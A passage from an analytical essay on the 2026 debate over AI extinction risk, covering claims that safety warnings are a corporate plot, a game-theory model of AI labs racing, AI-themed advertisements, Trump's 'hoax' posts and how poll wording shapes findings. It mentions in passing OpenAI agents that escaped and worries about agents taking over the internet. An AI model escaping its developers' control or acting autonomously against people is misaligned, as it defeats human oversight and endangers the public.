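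An operation of that kind should have an obvious beneficiary. Sacks is a Republican and his party held the White House, so he presumably meant the Democrats, but they kept campaigning on affordability. Meanwhile, Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate, said that "we must slow down development of AI", and a political committee funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres, as Hashim and colleagues reported. The alarm also continued after the vote on 3 November. Four days later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Somebody could still have timed a particular announcement with the election in mind, but showing that Coxon's resignation was orchestrated would require messages or payments linking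 him to a campaign.

### Researchers with nothing to sell

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest rebuttal in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), where he calls the advertising, distraction and capture theories all "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

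Alexander relies mainly on the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, for the opinions of outsiders. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says that the respondents had published at top AI venues, and Alexander says that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction, or of a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 10% or more, and 72% said that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

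People who already fear AI might be keener to fill in such a survey, so it matters how participants were recruited. In 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote individually to every author they could reach from six leading journals and conferences. They offered payment, and the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. The *FAQ* says the other rounds were very similar. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%.

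The 85% who did not respond could have biased the results considerably, but AI Impacts made two checks that bear directly on motive. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5%, the same as respondents overall. Industry and academic respondents both gave medians of at least 5%. This shows that the worry is common among people who have no AI model to sell, although it does not quite support Alexander's claim that academics are "just as concerned", because one group's median could still be well above the other's.

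The exact percentages are less certain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% when asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment without further conditions. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. The "over half" figure from 2024 is close to the top of that range, so it may not mean that researchers had become more worried.

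Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the more basic complaint that asking for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. It also discussed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on this danger. Ties to the movement are reasonable to know about when judging a survey's organisers, but they suggest conviction rather than the financial motive that theories about corporate gain require.

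Individual cases cannot show whether insiders are more worried than outsiders, because the people cited are in the news for being alarmed. Alexander lists Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to give his warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also gives estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of about 50%, and by Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, shares Huang's complaint that such percentages have no data behind them, but people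 can sincerely believe a poorly founded estimate.

Some people who have recently taken up the issue work outside the AI industry and have no obvious financial interest in companies such as OpenAI. Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He was afraid of extinction, and he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Timothy Gowers, who won the same medal in 1998, joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and that climate change had always been his "anxiety of choice".

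### Warnings that came before the companies

In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in technology. By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. His remedy was to get them to cooperate, and he proposed it nine years before there was a share offering to promote. It is recognisably the plan he published in September 2026.

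Altman also gave his warning before launching an AI company. In a blog post of February 2015, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and others announced OpenAI ten months later. Musk's case is more mixed. He told US governors in 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation, after he had helped to found OpenAI but before he founded his own AI company. In 2023 he signed the call for a pause and started a competing developer within months.

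These dates are strong evidence against the idea that Amodei or Altman invented the fear to raise money in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about why a company publicises it at a given moment. A company may have commercial reasons for publicising a sincere, long-held belief, and the people who hold the belief may not be the ones who decide to publicise it. Alexander's own history of OpenAI describes people there with different priorities. In 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei's faction cared more about safety and Brockman's more about business, and Alexander says that Brockman usually won.

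Early warnings also do not rule out the possibility that a warning was both sincere and profitable. People who took superintelligence seriously in 2013 had reason to fear it and reason to think that building it would be worth a fortune. The same belief could lead someone both to warn about superintelligence and to found a company to build it, which is all that Serazio's theory requires.

Alexander's remaining argument, that the plots would be stupid, is the weakest. It makes a plot less likely, but not "clearly false". Telling the public that your product may kill them is unlikely to win customers, and it invites regulation that could cost far more than the publicity is worth. Kayser-Bril himself notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a message that repels voters might still attract investors or talented recruits.

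A warning is better evidence of sincerity when an insincere person would be unlikely to give it. If honest and cynical chief executives would both say that AI might kill everyone, the statement does not help to tell them apart. Coxon's lost shares are better evidence, because a cynic would probably have kept them. A company could provide similar evidence by giving up part of its lead.

### The challenge to stop

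Sacks told Amodei and Altman, "Go ahead and pace the frontier. You are the ones setting it." He added that insisting on their preferred regulation first would look like blackmail. Vance told companies that thought they were building Frankenstein to "look inward" before asking the government for rules. Newport makes a similar argument.

AI companies may believe their own warnings of extinction even though they keep building AI. One of Newport's readers replied that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their product was dangerous and went on selling it. Another answered that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies advertise it. Both are right, but the first reply is enough to show that people can believe in a harm and keep causing it. An AI developer can also offer an excuse unrelated to greed, which is that stopping might achieve nothing if its rivals do not stop.

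A small example shows when that excuse works. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each either slow down or race. If both make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. A catastrophe would cost each company 100, and its probability is 1% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 8% if both race. The second racer adds little risk because one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Each company's payoff is its earnings minus its expected loss from catastrophe.

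| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A: 5 − 1 = 4; B: 5 − 1 = 4 | A: 2 − 6 = −4; B: 8 − 6 = 2 |
| **A races** | A: 8 − 6 = 2; B: 2 − 6 = −4 | A: 5 − 8 = −3; B: 5 − 8 = −3 |

A does better by slowing if B slows (a payoff of 4 rather than 2) and by racing if B races (−3 rather than −4). Each company would therefore slow only if the other did, which game theorists call an assurance game. A company in this position can sincerely ask for an agreement to slow down while it continues to race.

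Sacks has a good reply even here. If B can see A slow down, B's best response is to slow down too, so A could go first. If A is unsure how B will respond, it should still slow down if it thinks the chance of B doing the same is better than one in three. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within a day, which ought to have raised Amodei's estimate of that chance.

Slowing down first fails if B is less worried about catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts for only 20 in B's calculations, B gets 6.8 by racing and 4.8 by slowing when A slows, and 3.4 by racing and 0.8 by slowing when A races. B will therefore race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. Zuckerberg's rejection of a coordinated slowdown suggests that at least one real developer might behave like B. Developers in China may too, and a slowdown is hard to match if nobody can verify it. Sacks is right that a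 company needs no permission to slow down by itself, but competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Whether A should slow also depends on how large the loss from a catastrophe would be. When B races, slowing costs A 3 in lost business and cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. That cut is worth only 2 if the loss is 100, but more than 3 if the loss is above 150, and A should then slow even if B never does. Human extinction would be far worse than anything on a company's balance sheet, and including everyone else's losses would make the number much larger. So a company's excuse that its rivals are racing gets weaker as the danger it describes grows.

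However large the loss, a company can still defend itself by denying that slowing down unilaterally would reduce the risk at all. If A is the more careful company, withdrawing might give a reckless one the lead and leave the danger at 8%, or raise it. According to Coxon, many people at Anthropic believe something like this. It could be true, but every developer has an incentive to think itself the careful one, and they cannot all be right. The challenge from Sacks and Vance succeeds against a company that cannot show that its presence at the frontier makes the others safer.

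The claim also holds against a company that will not say what would make it slow down. A developer that really would slow down if its rivals did could publish its terms, stating what it would stop doing, which competitors would have to do the same, and what evidence it would accept. If the rivals then met those terms and the developer kept racing, it could no longer use them as an excuse.

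## Ridicule of AI fears in advertising and politics

During the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, Amazon showed an advertisement in which an AI assistant appears to kill a film star several times. The Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, drew a record 127.7 million US viewers in 2025, far more people than sceptics reach with the essays and interviews in which they give their reasons. By September 2026, the US president was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

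Jokes about AI fears make the feared event look silly, while labels such as "doomer" do the same to the people who hold the fears. People often group hoax claims with these as mockery, but calling a fear a hoax accuses somebody of lying, which is a factual charge and needs evidence.

### Amazon's murderous assistant

The 60-second film advertises Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant, and stars Chris Hemsworth, who plays Thor in the Marvel films, and his wife, Elsa Pataky. Ads of the World's *Alexaaaa+* (2026) credits it to Amazon's in-house team and the production company Hungry Man.

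In Amazon's Super Bowl ad, Hemsworth comes home calmly holding a large snake, finds Pataky chatting to Alexa+, and panics. He warns her that the assistant will act friendly "and then try to kill us", according to the dialogue in MediaPost's *Amazon Twists AI Phobia In Super Bowl Ad*. Alexa+ asks how it would do that. "A billion different ways," he says, and the ad acts out a few of them. DesignRush's *Chris Hemsworth Fears Alexa+ Is Out to Get Him* lists a garage door that decapitates him, a pool cover that traps him underneath and an ambush by a bear. Pataky is unmoved, and Alexa+ tells Hemsworth he seems tense and suggests a massage with a cinnamon scrub. He is delighted that it can arrange one and stops being afraid.

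The joke is that Hemsworth is relaxed about the dangerous snake in his hand but terrified of a polite voice. Alexa+ asks him roughly the question Marcus asks people who predict extinction, but only Hemsworth gets to answer it here, and his answer is a comic one that includes a bear. Pataky is the sensible character for viewers to side with, though she offers no reasons either. The massage then ends the argument by showing Hemsworth that the assistant is useful, which he had never disputed. A system that can book a massage might also be able to close a pool cover, but nobody returns to whether the assistant is safe.

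The film also makes the fear easier to laugh at by choosing an odd version of it. Hemsworth imagines a machine plotting against one man in his own house, whereas the usual argument for extinction risk does not depend on malice. That is reasonable in a comedy, but it means the advertisement does not address that argument.

Amazon seems to have made the advertisement to sell Alexa+. It had recently made the product available to everyone in the United States, and it describes the advertisement as introducing Alexa+ to millions of viewers. Jo Shoesmith, a senior creative executive at Amazon, said the garage-door "guillotine" would entertain people while they also saw how helpful the product was. Some customers are nervous about having AI in their homes, so Amazon has an obvious commercial reason to joke about those fears. The advertisement itself is not evidence of a plan to weaken regulation,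 but internal messages connecting the campaign with Amazon's lobbying, for example, would be.

Viewers enjoyed the advertisement. It scored 3.33 in USA Today's Ad Meter, a public rating of Super Bowl advertisements, and tied for tenth out of 54, according to More About Advertising's *The big winners in a below par Super Bowl ad fest*. Budweiser won with 4.00. The measurement company iSpot, which surveys viewers, ranked it third for likeability. EMARKETER's *The top three Super Bowl ads tapped into emotion and brand recognition* gives its score as 729 on a scale of 1 to 950, against a Super Bowl norm of 641.

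People who study marketing liked Amazon's Alexa+ advertisement less. A student panel at Northwestern University gave it a C, and Kellogg School of Management's *2026 Kellogg Super Bowl Ad Review Results* (2026) calls it a "bizarre message" at a time when people were already nervous about AI. Tim Calkins, who teaches marketing at Northwestern, told Durbin, Anderson and Grantham-Philips (2026) that it might reinforce "some people's very real concerns". Their article, *Super Bowl ads go for silliness, tears and nostalgia*, notes that Amazon had laid off 16,000 corporate workers days earlier. In a trade review, *Don't Fret, Chris Hemsworth. Amazon's Alexa+ Isn't Plotting Your Demise*, Gianatasio praised the craft but wondered whether the advertisement worked as an "unintentional warning".

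The public and the students disagreed about other companies' AI assistants too:

| Super Bowl advertisement | Ad Meter score | Kellogg grade |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Alexa+) | 3.33 | C |
| Google (Gemini) | 2.94 | A |
| OpenAI | 2.48 | C |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2.45 | A |

The public preferred the advertisement about murder, but may have been responding more to Hemsworth and the bear than to AI. The Kellogg reviewers considered whether an advertisement made the product's benefit clear. Neither rating measured whether viewers felt safer afterwards, which only an experiment could establish.

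### Reassurance from Meta, gravestones from Anthropic

Meta launched its own campaign on 23 July 2026, without jokes about people who fear AI. In a film showing concerts, snowboarding and laughing children, a narrator says that some people "will have you believe AI will make us less connected" and leave us behind. He says viewers may call Meta optimists, dreamers or "whatever the hell you want", but the company is "betting on people". He never mentions extinction. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reports that the film is part of a wider campaign promoting Meta's vision of AI.

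According to Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI*, a Meta spokesperson told reporters that the campaign offered an alternative to "AI doomers" and others who had "sketched out a dystopian vision". The advertisement itself does not use the label "AI doomers".

The soundtrack, David Bowie's "Five Years" (1972), was a strange choice because the song imagines people learning that the Earth has five years left. Meta's excerpt skips the opening. Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, told WIRED that Bowie had explained the song as optimistic, and supplied a 1972 quotation about turning fear of the future into "a wave of optimism". But Bowie's drummer, Mick Woodmansey, said the band knew it was "about the end of the world and pretty depressing", and that Bowie cried while recording it. Advertisers often ignore what a song is about (a cruise line once used an Iggy Pop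 song about heroin), so the choice may not have been a hidden joke about extinction.

Marketing scholars thought Meta was trying to change the subject. In Osmonbekov's *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* (2026), Ana Babic Rosario of the University of Denver said that nostalgia "shifts attention away from more contentious conversations". Mara Einstein of Queens College complained that showing happy people did nothing to explain how AI would affect users of Meta's platforms. AdNews' *Meta's 'The future is for everyone'* (2026) quotes similar objections from the advertising industry. The film is very unlikely to have been a response to the news of the escaped OpenAI agents, which came in the same week as the launch, because a film like this takes longer than a few days to make.

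Anthropic had tried nearly the opposite approach two weeks earlier. Its film, made by the agency Mother London, ran during a World Cup quarter-final. It opens with a burning house, and then a voice asks whether anyone can trust AI over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and a cemetery appears. About halfway through, the questions turn to whether AI might cure diseases or make somebody a better teacher, and the film closes with families and a humpback whale.

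Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took the gravestones in Anthropic's film as an acknowledgement of the fear that AI could kill everyone. That is the natural reading, but Anthropic left viewers to make the connection. *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company's accompanying announcement, lists worries about jobs, creative work, human agency and AI in the wrong hands, but does not mention extinction. The film's stated purpose was to get the public to send in difficult questions, and Anthropic promised to report publicly on what it was doing about them. Landymore suspected that the company mainly wanted to look like the industry's good guys, though it could easily have wanted the questions as well.

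Anthropic's film is an exception to the pattern Serazio found, in which AI commercials sell convenience and empowerment. But like Amazon's ad, it raises a fear of AI and then moves on without addressing it. Amazon's ad turns to a massage for Hemsworth and Anthropic's film to a whale, and neither explains what would stop a dangerous system. Amodei's September essay at least tried to explain this.

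The film soon attracted ridicule of its own. One widely shared post mocked Anthropic for raising the danger of superintelligence by showing gravestones "for half a second". Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire". He had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and two months later he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, so he apparently found the advertisement ridiculous but still accepted its warning.

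Fast Company's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* describes a bind for AI companies, in which a playful advertisement trivialises serious issues and a solemn one looks insincere. Critics can overstate how much the public dislikes these advertisements, though. Cole (2026), in *Who asked for this?*, writes that recent commercials from companies including Amazon's doorbell company Ring, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had "missed the mark for audiences", and adds that "people hate it". But Ring's Super Bowl advertisement, about finding a lost dog, had topped iSpot's likeability ranking.

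### The word "doomer"

The word "doomer" was in use by 2008 on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that oil production would soon go into permanent decline. It meant someone who expected civilisation to collapse as a result, and some people happily applied it to themselves. In 2018 users of the anonymous message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a depressed young man with a cigarette. The word also became a name for people who believed it was too late to prevent climate disaster. It became common in arguments about AI around 2023, especially among those who wanted faster development.

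The word "doomer" originally implied fatalism, so it doesn't suit most of the people it now describes. Coxon, Hinton and Amodei all want action on the danger, which would be pointless if doom were certain. The label also covers people whose estimates of the danger differ as widely as Hinton's and Kokotajlo's, so an argument against one of them may not work against the other. Journalists also use "doomer" as shorthand, so a headline containing it isn't always meant as contempt.

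*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks blames alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he says is well funded and includes people from the Biden administration. The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex", in which arms makers and the armed forces shared an interest in military spending. Donors worried about AI do fund research and campaigning, so the charge of organisation has some basis. But donors who sincerely feared extinction would fund the same things, so the money is poor evidence of bad faith. Sacks presents himself as exposing a bid for regulatory capture, but he is also a technology investor with a financial interest in the outcome of the argument.

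### The president's hoax

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In another post, reproduced in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and ridiculed the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". Like Amazon's scriptwriters, he picked an easily mocked version of the fear, whereas Amodei's immediate worry was software agents taking over the internet.

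Calling something a hoax implies that someone knows it is false, but Trump was vague about who that was. Basu reports that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put it in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. The comparison encourages his supporters to see warnings about AI as another attack on him, but it doesn't identify anyone who is lying. Some of the most prominent people giving the warnings, including Musk and Altman, were not obvious participants in a Democratic plot.

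Two of his other remarks fit badly with the accusation. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that there was something to guard against. He may accept that AI can do harm and reject only the idea that it could take over. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as criticism of their business sense, but it is a better argument that they are sincere, because people rarely tell lies that would ruin them. It also contradicts Sacks's theory that the companies want regulation because they would profit from it.

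Later that day Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over," and then called the whole thing a hoax, according to Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026). Trump said the resistance to AI was helping people who did not want it to succeed, possibly "political people" or China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports Huang's reply that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

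The two men agreed less than the scene suggested. In the same interview Huang rejected predictions of the end of the world, but he praised Coxon's "great courage", which suggests he did not think Coxon was taking part in a hoax. He also said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously and advised any company that felt out of control to pause or pace its work. He was more suspicious of companies with something to sell, which is consistent with trusting an employee who resigns. The week before, he had asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem", suggesting that alarm about cybersecurity helped the security industry find customers.

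Trump's stated reasons for defending AI were economic and strategic. He told the audience that it was "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", complained about states that refused permits for data centres, and has repeatedly argued that restraint would let China overtake the United States. Basu adds a personal motive, that Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a journalist's interpretation, and the posts do not show whether Trump privately thinks the danger is zero. His opposition to regulation was not new. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026. A week after the call he was still dismissing the idea of robots attacking people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*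 (2026).

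## What polls find, and how the question changes the answer

When Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, roughly a quarter to three-quarters of Americans shared it, depending on the measure. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Jain's figure comes from a poll for the magazine The Argument in early summer, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so opinion may have shifted between the two polls. The questions were also very different, which probably matters at least as much.

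### How pollsters make a poll

Poll results depend partly on who is polled. Quinnipiac polled US adults, The Argument polled registered voters, and the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI regulation, polled likely voters. Older people can be more or less worried than younger people, depending on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 73% of likely voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But when YouGov asked in April 2023 about AI ending the human race, adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 or over. A sample with more older people could therefore show more general concern about AI but less concern about extinction.

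The pollster then needs a sample. In a probability sample, a random draw decides whom the pollster invites. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel recruited this way, with 1,320 respondents in June and July 2026. Opt-in panels are cheaper and consist of people who volunteered to answer surveys online. The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 respondents from such panels. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, but it first draws a random sample from a large government survey and picks panel members who resemble the people in that sample.

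No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If people who join web panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, their views on AI may differ too, and weighting won't correct for that.

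The order of the questions and of the possible answers can also influence people. For example, a question about rogue AI may still be on their minds when they reach one about regulation. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey by a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, the pollsters shuffled the items in a list and reversed the order of the answers for half the sample. Order can still affect each person's responses, but the effects don't all favour the same item or answer.

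The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95 out of 100 such samples would give a result within that distance of the true figure. The margin is largest when *p* is 50%, at about 3.1 percentage points for the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents and 1.8 points for The Argument's 3,008. Tripling the sample therefore shrinks the margin by only about two-fifths.

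The AI Policy Institute states a margin of 4.2 points, presumably because it allowed for weighting. Weighting makes some answers count for more than others, so the result depends more on a few people. A simple random sample of about 540 would have the same margin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives 4.7 points for 1,004 likely voters. Politico in September and CBS News (2026) in May each polled 2,064 adults, but Politico stated a margin of 2.2 points and CBS News stated 2.7. Politico's figure matches the formula for a simple random sample, so the difference probably comes from the calculation and not the quality of the polls.

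These margins of error don't account for people who refuse to take part, misread the question or click at random. The formula also assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not. The margins also exclude the effects of the question's wording and answer options, which can change a result by much more than three or four points.

### What the main polls found

The London firm Public First polled Americans for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Amodei published his essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. YouGov had asked a similar question for Yahoo eleven months earlier, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is about a milder fear, that AI models will harm people without anyone telling them to. The question wording in the table comes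 from published accounts, which may have shortened it.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Do you worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people"? | Most do |
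| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity"? | 63% at least moderate |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that "humanity would go extinct because of AI"? | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% somewhat or very likely |

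Politico's 63% depends on which answers are counted. In that poll, 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. A Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *Poll: Most Americans believe the risk of AI destroying humanity is real* (2026), adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. A journalist could therefore have reported 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% as the headline figure. The headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) overstates the result, because the poll shows a majority only if it includes people who called the risk moderate, and most of them were probably not terrified.

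The number of answers on offer also matters, as polls on whether voters like AI show. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026 found 26% favourable and 46% negative, according to The Washington Times (2026). In April, Fox News found 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable, as Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. NBC's figures leave 28% of voters who took neither side, while Fox's leave only 3%, so Fox's question seems to have pushed people in the middle to choose. The 17-point difference in favourable answers does not mean that AI became that much more popular in a few weeks.

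That can't explain a third result, from a July poll by HarrisX. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that 56% of the 2,011 registered voters polled viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. NBC and Fox found different levels of support, but both found that more people dislike AI than like it. HarrisX found the opposite. The sample, the earlier questions or the exact wording could explain the difference. A single poll is therefore weak evidence even of whether more Americans like AI or dislike it.

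### Concern, possibility and likelihood

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, as the typical researcher did in the AI Impacts surveys, could tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, because even a 5% chance of everyone dying is terrible. They might tell Politico that the risk was moderate. But they would have to tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. Similarly, homeowners worry enough about fire to buy insurance, though hardly any expect their house to burn down. The 27% and the 73% can therefore both be accurate, and many people could have given both answers.

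"Concern" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that people might use the word to report how likely they think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. In its own poll, in April 2023, 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Daily worry may well have grown since, but Quinnipiac's 73% still doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans worry about AI in their daily lives.

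Quinnipiac's question was easy to agree with because it asked only whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which a system could do without causing extinction. YouGov has long used a stronger phrase, about AI causing the end of the human race. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from about the same time as Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Even the figure for liberals is well below Quinnipiac's for all adults. The two pollsters also recruit people differently, but the choice of "threaten" over "cause" probably explains much of the gap.

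Quinnipiac's 73% may not all be afraid of losing control of AI either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Somebody who expects a terrorist to use AI to make a virus could truthfully say that AI threatens human survival and still agree with LeCun that machines have no wish to dominate anyone.

The Argument's 27% is harder to reconcile with Yahoo's 53%, since both polls asked about likelihood. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct" and could include the collapse of society or a loss of human purpose. The Argument polled registered voters, while Yahoo polled adults and had them rate several predictions in turn. That last difference may matter most, because Yahoo's respondents rated nearly every prediction likely. In that poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "will never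 surpass human intelligence", and 63% said the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that people could not control it. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely.

Those people may have had no idea what will happen, in which case they could reasonably call each of two rival outcomes "somewhat likely". Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, especially on subjects they rarely think about. Yahoo's 53% is therefore better evidence that most Americans can imagine AI destroying humanity than that most expect it.

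Neither question gave a time frame. Someone who thinks AI will cause human extinction in the year 4000 could answer yes to both and be no more alarmed about this decade than Huang is.

### What two polls checked in 2023

Pollsters were already worrying about these problems in the spring of 2023, soon after the pause letter. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. Critics on social media and in the press objected that the preceding questions had swayed people's answers. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

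YouGov ran the poll again with 1,000 adult citizens and made several changes at once:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the one about extinction.
- It began with questions about humanity ending from any cause.
- It listed AI among nine possible causes.
- It let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, and did not ask those who said so how concerned they were.

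Despite all this, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same total of 46%.

This is good evidence that the earlier questions had not created the concern. It doesn't show that wording makes no difference, because YouGov changed what surrounded the question but not its central phrase. Quinnipiac's question and The Argument's differ in the central phrase itself.

In the second poll, AI's 46% placed it fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion came last, with 25% at least somewhat concerned about one ending humanity. Some of that 25% may be sincere, but the figure suggests that a fair number of people will express concern about any catastrophe a pollster names. YouGov also noted that only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about AI causing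 it, even though AI is only one possible cause. Naming a cause seems to make the idea of extinction more vivid.

Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults later in April 2023 and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population. It asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five. About 4% chose AI, the lowest share, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. The 4% includes only people who ranked AI first, so it doesn't show that the other 96% dismissed the risk. Someone who thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI would have chosen nuclear war, however frightened they were of AI, and in principle AI could have been everyone else's second choice.

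Rethink Priorities also added deadlines to the question. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov, which set no deadline, had found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The two polls also used different answer scales, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

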